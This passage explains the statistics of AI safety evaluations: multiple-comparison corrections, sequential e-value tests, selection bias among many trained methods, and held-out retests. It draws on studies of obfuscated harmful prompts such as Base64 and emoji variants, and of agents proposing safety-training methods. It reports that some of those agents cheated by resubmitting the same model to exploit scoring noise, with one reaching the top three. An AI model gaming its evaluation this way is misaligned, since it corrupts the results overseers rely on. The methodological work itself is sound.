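Without a correction, five categories show a significant change. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

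Patra and Jha compared the methods in simulated studies with 20 outcomes, three of which had real effects. Uncorrected tests detected 2.4 of the three effects on average, but 58% of the studies had at least one false positive. Bonferroni and Holm each detected about 1.3 effects and reduced the share of studies with a false positive to between 4% and 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg detected 1.5 effects, with false positives in 11% of studies.

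Evaluators need about twice as many prompts to keep 80% power after a Bonferroni correction for 30 or 40 comparisons. Kotawala puts the factor at 2.11 for the 40 comparisons of open-weight models described earlier. With the correction, the benchmarks were too small to resolve 14 of those comparisons, up from 11 without it.

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how the developer will use the results. A developer who announces every category that improved needs a correction. If the aim is to find categories that got worse, a correction makes real declines harder to detect, and a false alarm may require only a second test. It is then better to test without a correction and look more closely at each apparent decline.

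### A study with 30 comparisons

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) shows how a Bonferroni correction interacts with rare failures. Maddula gave five models 300 harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms, such as added emojis, numbers in place of letters, or Base64 encoding. The study compares prompt types rather than models before and after training, but the statistics are the same. For each model, Maddula used an exact McNemar test to compare each altered form with plain text. This gave 30 comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/30, or 0.00167.

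Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful responses to 10 of the 300 plain requests and to none on three of the altered forms. With ten discordant requests, all changing in the same direction, the exact P value is 2 × 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 0.00195, which is above the limit. Even eliminating all ten failures therefore could not count as a significant improvement. The model would have needed at least 11 failures on the plain requests, compared with six without the correction. Llama 3.1 8B had only two failures, so its smallest possible P value for an improvement was 0.5. Gemma 2 9B had 36 failures on the plain requests, and the drop to one on the requests with emojis was clearly significant.

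The Holm correction would have changed the result for Llama 3.2 3B. Sixteen of the 30 comparisons were significant under Bonferroni. After those, Holm's limit for the next P value is 0.05/14, or 0.0036, so all three drops to zero would have counted as significant with the same protection against false positives. Limiting the comparisons to six in advance would also have worked, because a drop from eight failures to zero would then be significant.

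Even a significant result would not have shown that the model had become safer on these prompts, because Llama 3.2 3B misunderstood 92% of the Base64 requests and about half or slightly less of the requests in the other two forms. Maddula therefore counts misunderstandings separately from safe responses. Safety training that damaged a model's ability to understand requests would also reduce harmful responses without making the model safer.

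### Checking the results before the test is finished

A developer may check the results as they arrive and stop as soon as the gain is significant. Each check is another chance for a false positive. Patra and Jha simulated trials with no true effect and up to 100 checks each, and 37.6% of them reached P < 0.05 at some point.

If the developer plans the checks in advance, a group-sequential design can keep the total false-positive rate at 5% by using stricter thresholds at the early checks. With one check halfway through, for example, the thresholds could be about 0.005 at that check and 0.048 at the end. The final test then loses very little power.

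Tests based on e-values allow any number of unplanned checks. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can represent the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can stop and declare a significant result as soon as it does.

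In a paired comparison, the gambler bets on the discordant prompts. In the running example with an intra-prompt correlation of 0.5, about 63% of these prompts favour the trained model, compared with 50% if training makes no difference. A gambler who expects this multiplies the stake by 1.25 when only the untrained model fails and by 0.75 when only the trained model fails. For a two-sided test, the gambler puts half of the initial unit on each direction, so the half staked on an improvement has to grow 40-fold.

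The betting test needs about 6,000 prompts on average to succeed. The ordinary paired test has 80% power at 6,200 prompts, and the betting test has roughly a two-thirds chance of having succeeded by then. Unlike the ordinary test, the betting test can then continue with more prompts.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a bet of this kind, based on the ratio of two probabilities, is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without its rule for stopping in favour of the null hypothesis. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how soon several betting tests stop in simulated evaluations.

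Betting tests need even more data when the developer does not know what size of gain to bet on. In Patra and Jha's simulations, an ordinary test with 200 people per group had 52% power, while betting tests had detected the same effect in only 17% to 21% of trials by that point. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, allowing for unlimited checks multiplied the required number of questions by 2.15. A group-sequential design is usually the better choice for a developer who can plan two or three checks.

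### The best of 150 methods

Choosing the method with the best score exaggerates its benefit, even without a significance test. If 150 methods are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard errors on average.

Suppose that all 150 methods leave the harmful-output rate at 2.0% and the developer tests each on its own 10,800 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is 0.13 percentage points, so the best-scoring method will appear to lower the rate by about 0.36 points. Using the same prompts for every method reduces this to about 0.25 points if the methods' results have a correlation of 0.5, because the methods share some of the sampling error. Selecting the best-scoring method leads to regression to the mean, as does selecting prompts on which the old model failed.

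The exaggeration is smaller when the methods really differ, because the winner then owes more of its lead to merit. If the true rates have a standard deviation τ and each measurement has a standard error *s*, the winner looks too good by about

2.6 *s*² / √(τ² + *s*²)

This is 1.9 standard errors if τ equals *s*, and 0.8 if τ is three times as large.

Chen and colleagues faced this problem on a large scale. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received its score on three to five benchmarks. They proposed 1,601 methods in total.

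The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on each of the seven kinds of failure for which human researchers also submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' score is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150. There were only about four human ideas per failure, and the top score among four equally good methods overstates their true performance by only about one standard error on average. Part of the agents' lead could come from picking the best of more methods.

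Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor confirmed 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three for its kind of failure.

### Held-out tests

Chen and colleagues checked the winning methods with two further tests. The first was a benchmark that the agents never saw. For each of the ten kinds of failure, the method with the highest score on the original benchmarks beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. The held-out results played no part in choosing these methods, so selection cannot explain the improvement.

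They then chose among the leading methods by their held-out scores, which made those scores slightly too good as well. When three methods are equally good, the highest-scoring one looks about 0.8 standard errors better than it is. For an unbiased result, they used an audit that had not influenced any of their choices. This was Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour from another in conversation. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

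The audits also suggest that the top-ranked methods were little better than those in the middle of the ranking. On deception, where 10 is the worst score, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so it is still uncertain whether the benefit levels off above the middle of the ranking.

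Held-out tests can also show that a method helps only on prompts like those used to select it. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the highest-scoring one closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks, the figures were 2% and −12%, where the negative figure means it did worse than the untrained model. The difference is too large to be due to luck, and new prompts from the original benchmark would not have revealed it. A good retest therefore includes both fresh prompts of the original kind, which remove the bias from selection, and prompts from a different source.

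### Retesting on fresh prompts

Retesting adds little work because only the apparent winners need it. In the example with 100 methods, about ten will show a significant gain at the 5% threshold, and eight of those gains will be real. Testing those ten again with the same number of new prompts adds about 10% to the total testing. The table compares this with a single test at a stricter threshold.

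| Procedure | Relative cost | Useful methods adopted | Useless methods adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.25 |
| One test at 0.5% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| One test at 0.5% with more prompts | 1.7 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| Test at 5%, then retest at 5% | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.06 |

The retest removes more false discoveries than the stricter threshold and keeps more of the useful methods than a stricter test of the original size. It also gives an unbiased estimate of each gain, as long as the developer reports only the retest result, whether or not it is significant.

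Testing on fresh prompts cannot correct for a lucky training run. Suppose that harmful-output rates vary across repeated runs of a useless method with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, as assumed earlier. The safest of 150 such models would truly be about 0.8 points safer than average, so the difference would remain even on a very large set of fresh prompts. Researchers would have to repeat the training to discover that the method is useless.
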